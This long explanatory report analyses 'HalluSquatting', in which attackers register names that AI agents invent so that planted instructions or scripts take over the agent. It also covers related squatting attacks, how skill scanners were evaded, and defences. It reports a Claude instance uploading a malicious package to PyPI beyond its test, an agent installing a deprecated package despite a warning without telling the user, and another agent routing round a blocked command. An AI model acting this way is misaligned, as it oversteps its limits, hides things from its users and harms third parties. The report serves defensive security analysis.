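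The models that resisted also left legitimate tasks undone. Opus 5.5 gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and Sonnet 5.5 gave none to 16. Small, fast models like Luna are a natural choice for routine work, as Nakibly and Babo point out, so the most exposed model may be one that companies use heavily.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the same models would withstand HalluSquatting. Each model gave only one response and had imitation tools, so the test couldn't follow an attack through several steps. In many of the 43 attacks, the agent was also asked to do something far from its job, such as sending out secret keys while sorting bug reports. A request to run a setup script is probably harder to recognise as hostile when the user has just asked the agent to set up the project.

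### How the team kept the tests safe

The team got approval for its plans from its institution's ethics board before it began. It used separate procedures for repositories and skills, because a skill stays on the user's machine after installation.

The team published copies of genuine skills on ClawHub, so a stranger who installed one by accident would still get a working skill. For the full attack, the team added the harmful code only to a copy on its own machine. It removed the public skills at the end of the study and says it won't release the harmful copy.

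For the repository tests, the team put fake access keys on its test machines and confirmed that the script found them and sent them to the team's server. The Hacker News describes the test files as harmless placeholders. They did no harm in the experiments, but the description understates what the script could do, because it would have sent real keys too.

The paper gives two accounts of where the script was. The main text says that the team briefly put the harmful files in the GitHub repository it had registered. The ethics appendix says that the repository only ever held a harmless copy, and that the team altered the files on its test machine after the assistants had downloaded them. The limitations section agrees with the appendix.

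If the main text is right, a stranger's agent could have fetched the harmful version during that period and sent real keys to the researchers. The chance was probably small, since the team made the repository private between experiments, but the safeguards were supposed to rule it out. If the appendix is right, no stranger was at risk, but the assistants didn't receive the harmful files the way a victim's would. The appendix's account is hard to reconcile with the runs in which Gemini CLI and Cline cloned the repository and read the README without pausing, because the team would have had to change the files between those two steps, and the paper doesn't say how it did that.

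### How far the results extend

For skills, the paper states that the team tested the two steps separately and multiplied the results. This is reasonable if an assistant treats a skill the same way whether it came from ClawHub or from the researchers. That assumption is plausible because the installed files would be the same, but nobody observed the attack run from the user's request to the attacker's control of the command line without a researcher stepping in.

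The repository tests used only one project, so the 62% rate of execution after download may not hold for others. A planted script attracts less suspicion in a project that normally needs a complicated setup than in one that people only read, such as a list of links. Measuring how much this matters would require testing several kinds of projects.

Every overall rate also holds only if the harmful files stay online until someone's agent asks for them. The team says its tests skipped the malware checks on both sites, so it has no results on how long such files would last. It believes an attacker could get past the checks, and cites other researchers' success in evading skill scanners as support.

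## Is the attack new, and has anyone used it?

Spira and colleagues cite a count of 824 malicious skills on ClawHub to show that harmful files can survive there. Criminals were therefore using the marketplace before anyone described HalluSquatting. In the main documented campaign, though, they got people to install malicious skills by making them look useful, not by waiting for an assistant to get a name wrong. No confirmed attack has used HalluSquatting.

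The idea behind the attack is older than its name. By 2023, researchers were already registering names that AI had invented. Spira and colleagues argue that HalluSquatting differs from these earlier attacks. Their argument holds when planted text makes an agent misuse its own tools, but it is much weaker when the agent runs a malicious program, because the earlier attacks could also cause that.

### From typing errors to invented packages

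The older attacks mostly involve packages of ready-made code, which developers install by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Neither registry reviews a new user's first upload, according to Churilov, so anyone with an email address can publish a package under a name that isn't taken.

Typosquatters register names one or two characters away from a popular package's name and wait for someone to mistype it. In 2021 Alex Birsan showed that a similar attack could work without a typing error. Many companies use private packages whose names nobody has registered publicly. If an outsider registers one of those names, the company's tools may fetch the public package instead. Birsan used this to get into Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies.

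Bar Lanyado, another security researcher, applied the idea to AI in 2023. Lanyado noticed that language models kept recommending a package that didn't exist. The invented name matched a real command in a tool from the AI company Hugging Face, but developers install the tool under a different name. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The wrong name also appeared in the installation instructions for a research project at Alibaba.

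The downloads show that the name attracted traffic, but not how much of it came from AI. Some people may have guessed the name from the command, and security companies' scanners download new packages automatically.

In April 2025, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named the attack slopsquatting, after "slop", slang for poor AI output. The same year, Spracklen and colleagues published *We Have a Package for You!*, the first large measurement of how often models invent package names, at the USENIX Security conference. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, and 19.7% of the packages the models named did not exist. Commercial models invented 5.2% of their packages and open-weight models invented 21.7%. The overall rate is closer to the open-weight figure because most of the results came from those models.

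The team collected 205,474 different invented names, and 81% of them were each produced by only one model. Individual models were more likely to repeat their own invented names. When the team repeated requests ten times, 58% of the invented packages came up more than once, according to TechRadar's *"Slopsquatting" attacks are using AI-hallucinated names resembling popular libraries to spread malware*. Despite that headline, the article says there were no confirmed cases at the time.

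### Have newer models improved?

Churilov gave the same programming requests to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Churilov has since corrected the results, so two sets are in circulation. The November 2026 version replaces all earlier ones.

| Model | Invented packages, earlier versions | Invented packages, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.62% | 3.63% |
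| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.41% | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.80% | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.89% | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.10% | 5.02% |

The figures fell between versions of the paper because Churilov rechecked the same stored answers and found that about a fifth of the supposed inventions shouldn't have counted, not because the models improved. The largest group arose because the name that loads a Python package can differ from the name that installs it, so correct code seemed to mention a package that didn't exist. For Haiku 4.5, this explained 189 of the 296 mentions Churilov removed. Another 51 were of packages that existed but were missing from the 2025 lists used in the earlier versions, and 44 were of names that no registry would accept.

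For the new version, Churilov looked up each name in the live registries on 7 and 8 November. A name counted as missing only if two separate methods failed to find it on both days. The corrected rates are the ones to quote, but comparing them with the 2024 rates slightly overstates the newer models' improvement. Churilov used the earlier team's method of extracting names from code, so the 5.2% for commercial models in 2024 probably includes similar false alarms. By the uncorrected method, the newer models invented 4.6% to 6.1% of their packages, which is no improvement on 2024.

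The requests have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. But Churilov tested models answering from memory, and an agent that looks up each package before naming it could do much better.

All five models invented the same 104 names. More than half of these differ by one character from the name of a registered package, and these near matches account for 1,571 of the 2,699 times the models used a shared name. Slopsquatting and typosquatting therefore overlap a good deal, since models often invent names that a person might type by mistake.

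### Whether hijacking the agent makes it new

Like HalluSquatting, slopsquatting can put malware on a user's computer if an agent runs the install command. In the attack that Churilov describes, the malicious code runs on the developer's machine when the package is installed, before any program has to be finished or released. Spira and colleagues therefore understate what slopsquatting can do when they distinguish their attack from it by saying that theirs targets the agent itself and not the software it writes.

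The clearest difference is that HalluSquatting can work without malicious code. In some tests, text alone made an agent send out the user's conversation. A malicious package needs code to do the same, and a scanner can look for that code.

The tests in which coding assistants ran a script are less distinctive. The README planted for those tests read like a normal project's setup instructions and contained nothing addressed to an AI. A person who followed it would have run the same script. Criminals have been publishing malicious projects disguised as genuine ones for years, and this attack differs only in how the victim arrives at the project.

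Like typosquatting, HalluSquatting diverts people who want a particular, popular thing. A slopsquatted package, by contrast, may not correspond to any real package, because the model has named something that nobody was looking for.

Some of the coverage missed these distinctions. Business Standard and the security company Aviatrix both describe the HalluSquatting tests as covering packages and libraries, but the team tested repositories and skills. Business Standard also says the attack needs no malicious prompt. That is true of a fake website that steals passwords, but planted instructions are central to HalluSquatting.

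The Hacker News was therefore right to call the attack a new combination of old parts. Registering a name that AI invents and hijacking an agent with text were both known techniques. Spira and colleagues showed that an attacker can use such a name to deliver the text that hijacks an agent, and they measured how often this works. That is a real contribution, though a smaller one than discovering a new kind of attack.

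### Who registers the names that models invent

A researcher's test can show that an attack works, but not that criminals use it. If somebody has registered an invented name, that is better evidence of interest, especially if the name leads to malware. Harm is confirmed only if a victim received the malware.

Churilov's study is the best source on registrations. Of 2,282 package names that the models invented in April 2026, 25 (about 1%) had been registered by early November. One of the 25 had contained malware, which npm removed. Another was an openly declared reservation, and a third was empty. The other 22 contained files that Churilov did not inspect. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so the 25 can't all be counted as attempted attacks. There is also no sign that the malware reached anyone through an AI's mistake.

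Churilov accidentally published the list of shared names the day after sending it privately to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket, and it stayed public for six months. In that time, one of the 104 published names was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones. Both shares are about 1%, so publication had no visible effect.

The HalluSquatting paper prints some of the names the team found, which could have helped attackers. Churilov's result is mildly reassuring, but the study could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%. The archived copy of the list had only 20 downloads, so few people may have noticed it. A widely reported paper is likely to reach more would-be attackers.

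At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before Churilov's tests. These cases don't show that attackers were exploiting AI, because the malicious packages came first. The attackers may have chosen the names as misspellings of popular packages, and the models may have picked them up from their training data. The models still suggest these names to developers, but npm has replaced the malware with its own placeholders for the 13 names in its registry.

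### Phantom squatting and the phishing sites

The best-documented criminal registrations involve web addresses. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Phantom Squatting* on 30 June 2026. The title refers to registering a web domain that a language model has invented, such as a plausible but nonexistent login site for a bank.

Unit 42 sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small commercial models and extracted 2.1 million different web addresses from the answers. About 37% of the addresses did not work. The researchers monitored the unregistered domains to see whether anyone registered them. Their page describes six cases.

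| Organisation impersonated | When the name was registered | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Postal service's online marketplace | 23 days after the models produced it | Phishing for payment and identity details |
| Postal delivery service | 51 days after | Site offering a malicious Android app |
| Sports betting company | 45 days after | Fake site for stealing logins |
| Rival betting company | 40 days after | Similar site by the same attacker |
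| European retail bank | 35 days after | None described beyond a new registration |
| Bank in the United Arab Emirates | 11 months before | Site for stealing company logins |

News reports have mixed up the dates of two attacks on postal customers. In one, the models produced a false address for the marketplace on 8 March 2026, and an attacker registered it 23 days later, on 31 March. In the other, the models produced a false address for the delivery service on 18 February, and an attacker registered it 51 days later, on 10 April.

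These were real criminal sites. Unit 42 recovered the phishing kit used against the marketplace's customers. The kit could intercept card payments and bank transfers, and it let its operator relay one-time passwords. Records left on the server showed that the attacker had built it with an AI coding assistant.

Unit 42 goes further and says that attackers are actively exploiting addresses that models invent, but its evidence is circumstantial. The records show that the attacker used AI to copy the shop and write the kit's code, but Unit 42 doesn't report anything in them about how the attacker chose the address. A criminal impersonating a postal service will want a convincing address, and a model asked for the address of a service that doesn't exist will tend to produce one, so both can arrive at the same address independently.

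In the case of the bank in the United Arab Emirates, the attacker registered the name on 1 April 2025, but one of the two models in the study came out only in June. Unit 42 says that both models came out before the malicious domains were registered, which is wrong for this case. It also cites the case as proof that models and criminals arrive at the same names. That is a fair reading, but if criminals can find these names without the models' help, the other five cases don't show that they needed that help.

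Some matches would also be likely by chance, given the size of the watch list. To show that criminals favour names that models invent, Unit 42 would have to check whether those names are registered more often than equally plausible names that the models had not produced.

Unit 42's count of about 250,000 domains available to register looks too high. It also says that only 10.8% of the dead addresses, roughly 87,600, had an unregistered main domain, and there can't be more available domains than addresses containing one. The other dead addresses were missing pages or subdomains on domains that already had an owner. Unit 42 also designed its prompts to exploit known weaknesses in models, so ordinary users would probably see fewer invented addresses.

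None of the case studies reports how many people the sites deceived, or that an AI sent any of them there. The OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, nevertheless says that phantom squatting has led to stolen credentials. The sites were built to steal credentials and may well have done so, but their owners could have attracted victims by email or text message, as phishers usually do.

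### Instructions that point to names nobody owns

The strongest evidence that agents will fetch a stranger's code inside real companies comes from a test of llms.txt files, which websites publish to tell AI agents what the site contains. Software companies often include installation instructions in these files. In August 2026, researchers at an Israeli start-up reported scanning the sites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology firms. They found 8,265 llms.txt files, and 120 of them, each on a different site, pointed to a package or domain that nobody had registered. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes these figures from Ars Technica's report.

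The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded packages that did nothing except contact their server. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had run one. A few dozen more responses followed from other large companies and start-ups. The packages also reported which programs had launched them, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent.

This is a different kind of evidence from the HalluSquatting tests, because the agents belonged to strangers doing their own work. It shows that companies' existing security measures don't reliably stop an agent from installing code from an unknown publisher.

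The test shows little about how often models invent names, because the agents were following written instructions. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, the names could have been unclaimed because people made copying errors, renamed or abandoned a package, or published documentation that an AI had partly invented. Nobody has said how many of the 120 files were partly invented by an AI.

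Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* identifies the start-up as Pandex, gives slightly higher totals and says that the first response came after four minutes. It also describes a controlled test in which the researchers asked agents to build a small project using a company's documentation. OpenAI's GPT-5 Luna and Sol ran the planted package at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8, set to medium effort, ran it 30% of the time. Tom's Hardware attributes the high rates to the greater independence of leading models, but Opus 4.8 is also a leading model, so differences in how the companies train their models may matter as much.

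#### The Clerk case

One of the names appeared in a file on the website of Clerk, a login software company. The file instructed agents to run a command whose name nobody had registered on npm. According to Xakep's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026), an unknown attacker registered the name before the researchers could and uploaded malware. Clerk corrected the file after the researchers reported the problem.

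Clerk said that agents were safe if they had already installed the plugin containing the real command. Otherwise, the same instruction could fetch the malware. The confusion is much like the one Lanyado exploited in 2023, when models mistook the name of a command for the name of a package. In Clerk's case, the mistake was in the company's own documentation, so an agent could have fetched the malware without inventing a name.

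Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* described the malware as live and said the site was directing human visitors to it as well as agents. The Bosnian news site Mondo makes clear that it isn't known whether anyone's machine was infected. The case therefore shows that an attacker had taken a name from instructions written for AI and that the malware was available to agents, but not that it harmed anyone.

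#### When the attacker was an AI

In another incident, strangers' machines did download malware published under an unclaimed name, but the attacker was an AI. The security company Sophos describes the case, citing Anthropic's report. During a security test, Claude found a document with instructions for developers to install a Python package that wasn't on PyPI, the public registry. It made a malicious version and, instead of staying within the test environment, registered an account and uploaded the package to PyPI.

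The package was online for about an hour, and 15 legitimate systems downloaded it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to examine them, so Claude's code ran there without anyone having to get a package name wrong. This is a good reason not to count every download of a squatted package, including the 30,000 in Lanyado's test, as a mistake by a person or agent.

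### What criminals put in skills

Attackers have also targeted ClawHub, the marketplace used in the HalluSquatting tests. In February 2026 Koi found 341 malicious skills there (The Hacker News, 2026). Koi had examined all 2,857 skills available at the time, according to SC Media, so about one in eight was malicious. Of the 341, 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign, which used fake installation requirements to put password-stealing software on Apple computers.

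The skills in this campaign posed as useful tools, such as ones for following a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising videos. A user could find one, like its description and install it under its correct name. HalluSquatting would instead reach people who had asked for something else, but the malicious files could be much the same. Koi's findings support the team's view that attackers can publish harmful skills, but don't show whether any attacker has benefited from an assistant's mistake.

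They also describe ClawHub as it was in February, three months before it told the HalluSquatting team about its malware checks. The later count of 824 malicious skills shows that the problem was larger than Koi's first audit suggested, but it doesn't show how long each skill stayed available. That matters because an attacker who relies on assistants getting names wrong needs a skill to stay available until someone's assistant asks for it.

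More recent evidence concerns the kind of attack hidden in the files. Ox Security, another security company, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Among the agent skills it flagged as suspicious, 26% contained instructions meant to manipulate an agent and none ran code during installation, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The company also found that 44% contained instructions for agents to send data out. Among the MCP servers it flagged, which connect agents to outside tools and data, 22% contained manipulative instructions and 16% ran code when installed or loaded.

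This supports Spira and colleagues on an important point, because it shows that attackers already use plain text to turn an agent's own tools against its user. That is the part of HalluSquatting that differs most from slopsquatting. But the percentages are shares of the components that Ox flagged, not of everything it examined, so they don't show how common such skills are. Ox also reported what the skills contained, not whether an assistant had been looking for something else when it installed them.

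### No known attack by the HalluSquatting route

Nobody has publicly reported an attacker compromising a victim through a repository or skill registered under a name that an agent got wrong. The closest criminal cases involved malware under one invented package name, phishing sites at addresses that models also produced, and malware under a name in Clerk's instructions. There is no evidence in any of these cases that an AI's invented name led a victim to the attacker.

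The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that nobody has used the attack than it would be if the attack were easier to notice. A victim who asked for a popular project would receive a folder with the right name and probably a working copy of the software. Security programs might not flag the download either. In the llms.txt test, according to Xakep, the activity looked like a trusted agent using a standard tool to fetch a package from a well-known registry. If the software later stole a password, an investigator might record an ordinary malware infection without asking how the agent had found the project.

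A small number of successful attacks could therefore have gone unnoticed. A botnet on the scale of Mirai would be much harder to miss, because its traffic would reveal it even if nobody knew how the machines had been infected. So far, nobody has publicly traced a botnet to HalluSquatting.

Attackers may also have had little reason to try HalluSquatting. The people behind the ClawHub campaign could offer attractive skills directly, and whoever targeted Clerk only had to find a mistake in a public file. With HalluSquatting, an attacker has to work out which wrong names models will produce and then hope that enough agents skip the search. Attackers would have more reason to use it if marketplaces got better at removing obvious fakes and companies corrected their documentation, as long as agents kept guessing names.

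## What would stop it, and whose job is it?

HalluSquatting works only when agents guess names, and the simplest way to prevent guessing is to have the agent look the project up first. Spira and colleagues recommend this to the companies that build agents, and they have more evidence for it than for their other proposals, which include changes that GitHub and ClawHub could make. Other researchers have tested name checks, scanners and ways of improving the model's answers. Several of these measures can stop an invented name that nobody owns but may let it through once an attacker has registered it.

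### Searching before fetching

The best evidence comes from the wording tests in Cursor CLI, which covered three models and five recent projects. Of 1,500 runs, 1,381 produced a usable address, and 500 of those addresses (36.2%) were wrong. The assistant gave a wrong address in 62 of the 939 runs where it searched the web first (6.6%) and in 438 of the 442 where it didn't (99.1%).

If the assistant had searched every time with the same 6.6% error rate, about 91 addresses would have been wrong instead of 500. This is only an estimate, because the runs with and without a search also differed in model and wording. Some combinations of model and wording never led to a search, so there is no evidence of how well those models would have used the results. Models also differ in more than how often they search. In a separate test, Opus 4.5 searched in only 73% of its runs, yet none of its usable addresses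 was wrong.

Still, the search itself probably accounts for most of the difference. When the team asked Sonnet 4.5 to print the clone command for three of the projects, it searched in 80%, 50% and 30% of runs and gave the wrong one in 20%, 41% and 70%. The model and wording were the same each time, and the error rate was close to the share of runs without a search. In the separate test of ten projects, Sonnet was right whenever it searched and wrong whenever it didn't.

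The comparison also casts doubt on GPT-5.2's perfect score in one of the wording tests. The model made no errors when users asked for the address to clone from, although it never searched. Only four of the 442 addresses given without a search were correct, so the score can rest on at most four usable answers.

### Making the agent search

The team suggests three ways for a developer to make an agent search before it downloads, but didn't test any of them. The developer could show the model examples of plans that start with a search, watch for requests containing words such as "clone" or "install", or change the download tool so that it won't run until the agent has searched.

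The examples would still depend on the model, whose behaviour already varied a great deal with the wording. Checking for certain words would miss users who ask for a project in some other way. Changing the tool is the most promising option, because ordinary code would enforce the rule whatever the model's output. But an agent with a command line can write the clone command itself instead of using a special download tool, so the developer would have to check commands as well.

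Cursor's update in early 2026 left a gap. The new version nearly always searched when the user told it to clone the test project, but did so in only 10% of runs when the user asked it to print the command. A rule that applied only to downloads wouldn't close this gap, because in the second case the agent downloads nothing and the user runs the command later.

### When a search isn't enough

Most of the 62 errors after a search seem to come from the one project that shares its name with others. The published breakdown implies that the error rate after a search was about 2% or less for the other four projects. When several projects share a name, an agent could list them and ask the user which one they meant.

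The errors that remain after a search may also be less useful to an attacker. Gemini CLI searched in about 15% of its runs on recent projects, and every registrable name came from a run without a search. Seven of the 60 addresses it found by searching were wrong, but all seven belonged to existing repositories.

But nobody had planted anything in those tests, and once an attacker publishes a copy, a search can find it. For the three Chinese-documented skills on ClawHub, the search missed the genuine skills and ranked the team's copies first, with scores more than twice those of the runners-up. An assistant following a rule to search first would have installed the copy if it chose the top result.

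Web search may be safer for repositories, because far more pages link to a popular project than to a new copy. The team's full attack could have tested this, since its copy was online while the coding assistants were working, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 89 downloads followed a search.

An agent may also find the right information and ignore it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes a study by the security company Glow. It covered real coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server, meaning one its developers no longer maintain. In 98% of these sessions, the name seemed to come from the model's training data, and in the rest the user had asked for the old package. In one session, the agent looked the package up on npm, received the notice "This package is deprecated", and installed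 it anyway without telling the user.

That is a single session, and it involved a genuine but abandoned package, not a squatted one. The researchers examined only sessions where a deprecated server came up, so they can't say how often agents ignore a warning. Even so, the case shows why a developer shouldn't rely on the model to act on what it finds. The program around the model could stop the installation, or at least show the user the warning.

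### Checking that a name exists

An easier safeguard is to check whether the name exists. For packages, this catches an invented name that nobody has registered, which is a harmless error. It doesn't prevent an attack, because once an attacker registers the name, the registry lists it like any other package. The check would add even less for repositories, where the clone command already fails if nothing is at the address.

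In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) measured how much such a check might miss. They gave 300 programming requests to a small Llama model, then gave a larger one the requests that the small model failed on. Their program first looked up each Python package on PyPI. If the package existed, the program then checked whether it looked suspicious, mainly because it had no listed maintainers or no link to a GitHub page.

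The two checks together flagged packages 179 times. In 90 of those cases the package was already on PyPI, so the first check alone would have missed half of them. But 36 of the 90 involved a single name, which Python code uses to load a popular image library that people install under a different name. Without that name, the share missed drops to 38%. Raj and Sahu haven't established which of the flagged packages are malicious, low-quality or just obscure.

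The second check is reasonable, but it is weakest where HalluSquatting is most likely. A genuine new package may have few of the signs the program looks for, and Raj and Sahu expect it to look suspicious for months. An attacker could also make a squatted package look well maintained, but Raj and Sahu didn't test this. Their program ended with no flagged packages for 76% of the requests, but this figure doesn't measure the share of attacks it would stop.

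A better check would compare the download with the project the user asked for. In the attack on a popular repository, the copy is newer than the original and has fewer users. An agent could look for both repositories and treat the newer one as suspicious. Nobody seems to have tested this against HalluSquatting.

### Helping the model get the name right

Another approach is to improve the model's answer before anyone checks it. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways to do this without retraining the model. They asked eight small open-weight models to recommend packages for four programming languages.

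The best method on average was retrieval, in which a program finds relevant packages in the registry and adds them to the request before the model answers. It lowered the share of invented names from 29.7% to 18.1%, while asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer lowered it to 25.6%. The results differed greatly between languages.

| Language | No defence | Retrieval from the registry | Model revises its own answer |
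|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 11.5% | 19.0% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% | 18.1% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% | 31.9% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% | 33.4% |

Retrieval made seven of the eight models worse at JavaScript. Djire and colleagues suspect the cause was how they indexed or searched the npm registry, but they didn't confirm it. A search step that returns poor results can make a model perform worse than it would with no search at all.

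The defences were also much weaker when a request already contained an invented name. Without a defence, Mistral 7B invented 8% to 25% of its packages on ordinary requests, depending on the language, and 47% to 77% when the researchers told it to install something that didn't exist. Retrieval or self-revision gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but that rate was often still above 50%. This matters for agents that take names from someone else's instructions, as with the faulty llms.txt files.

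Like an existence check, the study by Djire and colleagues treated any name in the registry as valid, so it would have scored a recommendation of an attacker's package as a success. The results show which methods reduce invented names, and therefore the opportunities for squatters, but not whether those methods protect anyone once a squatter has registered a name.

#### Waiting for better models

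Larger models don't look like a solution either. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open-weight models requests that nobody could fulfil, because they were mathematically impossible or named software that didn't exist. The largest models, with at least 80 billion parameters, did much better than the smallest on the mathematical requests. But when a request named a nonexistent JavaScript or Rust package, they still wrote code for it 85% of the time, compared with 100% for the smallest models.

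A model can learn why an algorithm is impossible, but it can't work out from general principles that a plausible-sounding package doesn't exist. The models caught 86% of misspelt package names, perhaps because they knew the correct ones. The researchers tested models without tools and supplied the names themselves, so the 85% is weak evidence of how an agent that can search would perform.

Model makers could train for more caution, because the models are far from refusing too much. They wrongly refused only once in 1,547 answers to similar requests that could be fulfilled. In 19% of their fabricated answers, the models warned that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. An agent's developer could make it pause and search after such a warning. Otherwise, the warning may go unread in a long log.

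### Unique and reserved names

GitHub and ClawHub could make it harder to register the names that models invent. Spira and colleagues suggest that a platform could require every project name to be unique, by removing owners' names from addresses or by refusing a name that another owner already uses. This would prevent the most common form of the attack on repositories, in which a squatter publishes a project under the genuine project's name from a different account.

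A rule against repeated names on GitHub would cause serious problems. To propose a change to a project, a developer usually copies it into their own account, where it keeps its name. The rule would break this practice unless GitHub made an exception for copies, but an attacker could use that exception to copy a project and then alter it. GitHub would also have to decide what to do about the many unrelated projects that already share a name, and a squatter could claim a good name before the genuine project was ready to launch. The team doesn't discuss these problems.

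Requiring unique names wouldn't solve the whole problem either, because an attacker could still take a shortened name that no genuine skill uses. Every package on PyPI has a unique name, yet attackers squat there by registering similar ones. According to the paper, each skill on ClawHub also had a unique identifier, but assistants did worse there than on GitHub.

Reserving the most likely wrong names would be less disruptive. The platform would register them and redirect requests to the genuine project, so an agent that used a wrong name would still get the right files. Errors are concentrated on a few names, which helps attackers but would also let a few reservations catch many mistakes. In the direct test of ten recent projects, reserving the five top-ranked names that were available would have covered about 900 of the 1,602 registrable answers, or 56%. Reserving one name for each of the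 14 skills would have covered most or all of the failures.

The remaining names would be harder to cover, because many came from only one model. As projects became popular and companies released new models, the platform would also have to reserve more names before attackers registered them. GitHub would sometimes have to withhold an account name that a real person or company might want. Reservation is therefore more practical for ClawHub than for GitHub, and ClawHub told the researchers it was considering it. GitHub could limit the work to the most popular new projects and to addresses that agents were already requesting.

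ClawHub could also prevent some errors without taking a name away from anyone. It could encourage publishers to choose identifiers that match their skills' titles, and it could reword the installation guide. Changing a few words in the guide greatly reduced errors in the team's tests.

### Scanning what people publish

The team also wants platforms to look for prompt injection in what people publish. ClawHub told the researchers in May that its existing checks would stop a harmful release. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), published less than three weeks later, gives good reason to doubt this.

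The security company wrote four malicious skills and tested them against ClawHub's checks, a scanner from Cisco, and the three scanners used by another marketplace, skills.sh. Each of these missed at least one skill. Three of the skills took less than an hour to devise and build. The other took a few hours because the testers had to adjust its wording until the scanners accepted it.

ClawHub's checks combined a search for known malware with two AI models, one of them OpenAI's GPT-5.5. ClawHub also accepts only certain file types, and Trail of Bits found that this ruled out some attacks that worked elsewhere. This is useful because a limit on file types doesn't require the platform to recognise an attacker's intentions.

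Recognising intentions is much harder. An attacker can keep testing a skill against a public scanner and publish it only when it passes. Scanning is also expensive, so operators are tempted to use cheaper models or to read only part of a long file. And some legitimate skills contain suspicious-looking code, so a scanner strict enough to block all such code would block them too. Trail of Bits found that some of Anthropic's own skills for office documents contain code that looks highly suspicious, apparently to get round a technical restriction.

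The test shows that a competent attacker could get a malicious skill past the scanners, but it didn't measure what share of malicious skills they miss. The scanners may well stop many careless attackers, and ClawHub may have improved its checks since June. But HalluSquatting needs only one malicious skill to pass under the right name, so scanning may be worthwhile and still not be enough to support ClawHub's claim.

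GitHub would find scanning harder still, because the planted setup guide in the team's script tests looked much like those in genuine projects.

### Asking the user

If a bad download gets through, the user may still stop it when the agent asks for approval. Spira and colleagues doubt that this will work for long, because they expect people to give agents increasing independence. They call it "increasingly impractical" to assume that users will either supervise agents closely or avoid using them.

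The team bases this on the general trend and didn't test approval requests, but other figures support it. Bloom estimates nearly 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, or about 16 every working day before counting any other commands, and few people would examine each one carefully.

People may also approve more than they realise. Glow found a flaw in a deprecated MCP server that lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker could plant text that makes the agent run any command on the user's machine, and according to Help Net Security, the user's permission to browse the web would also cover those commands. Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. The server's maintainers said they wouldn't fix it because they had archived the project in May 2025.

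Asking users for approval is easier to justify if agents ask less often and give better information. A good time to ask is when the agent chooses a source for new software. The request could show the project's age and popularity, and whether the owner's name came from the user, a search or the model's memory. Someone who had asked for a project with 24,600 stars might then notice that the one the agent found had none. Users would find such a request easier to judge than a bare command, though the design would need testing with real users.

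### Containers and approved lists

A container limits the damage from any bad download, even if nobody notices the wrong name or the user chose the download deliberately. This is the best argument for NanoClaw's design, although the agent inside the container ran the planted code in every trial.

To protect the user's data and prevent a botnet, the container would also need limits on what it holds and where it can connect. An agent that is only trying out a new project doesn't need the user's main passwords or access to every address on the internet. A coding assistant has to reach GitHub, so the attacker's files could still get in, but a bot inside the container would be much less useful if it couldn't reach the attacker's server. The limits on connections have to cover all traffic, since ZeroClaw's agent got round a blocked command by using the browser.

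Companies can go further and let agents install only software from an approved list. Trail of Bits recommends this for skills, and also recommends fixing the exact version so that a later update can't change what the agent receives. It advises against using public marketplaces for agents that handle sensitive work. An approved list would stop most HalluSquatting, because an invented name wouldn't be on it. But the company has to pay someone to review the list, and the newest projects, which carry the highest risk, would be the last to appear on it. Employees who want those projects quickly would have a reason to bypass the list.

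### Who is best placed to act

Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, has considered a similar question for deprecated MCP servers. Developers could make their agents refuse to install these servers, but Cohen points out that this would protect only those agents' users. Cohen thinks model makers are unlikely to retrain their models because of the expense. The packages' owners could fix the flaws, and security companies could use a feature of many agents that lets another program inspect a command before it runs. Help Net Security quotes Cohen as saying that the last option "works today", though Cohen works for a security company.

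Project owners have much less power to stop HalluSquatting, because the genuine project has no flaw to fix and they don't control the copy. They can give the full address wherever they mention the project, which helps people who paste it but not those who heard the name from a colleague. Inspecting commands looks more useful, since a company could block downloads from unfamiliar accounts without waiting for Cursor or OpenClaw to change anything.

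Agent developers are the most responsible, because their product turns an incomplete request into a specific download. They can make the agent search before downloading, compare the candidates, ask the user about an ambiguous name and run new software in a container. None of this requires taking names away from other people or waiting for a better model. Their main objection, that users choose what to trust, is weak when the agent chose the download address.

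A dispute over another weakness shows how responsibility can fall to the people least able to handle it. In ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Ox Security describes a way to run commands through software built on MCP, the standard behind MCP servers. Anthropic, which created the standard, said this wasn't a valid vulnerability because the user had to approve the change. It later advised caution and said developers who used the code were responsible for securing it. Ox replied that tens of thousands of developers couldn't each be expected to find and fix a problem in the official tools.

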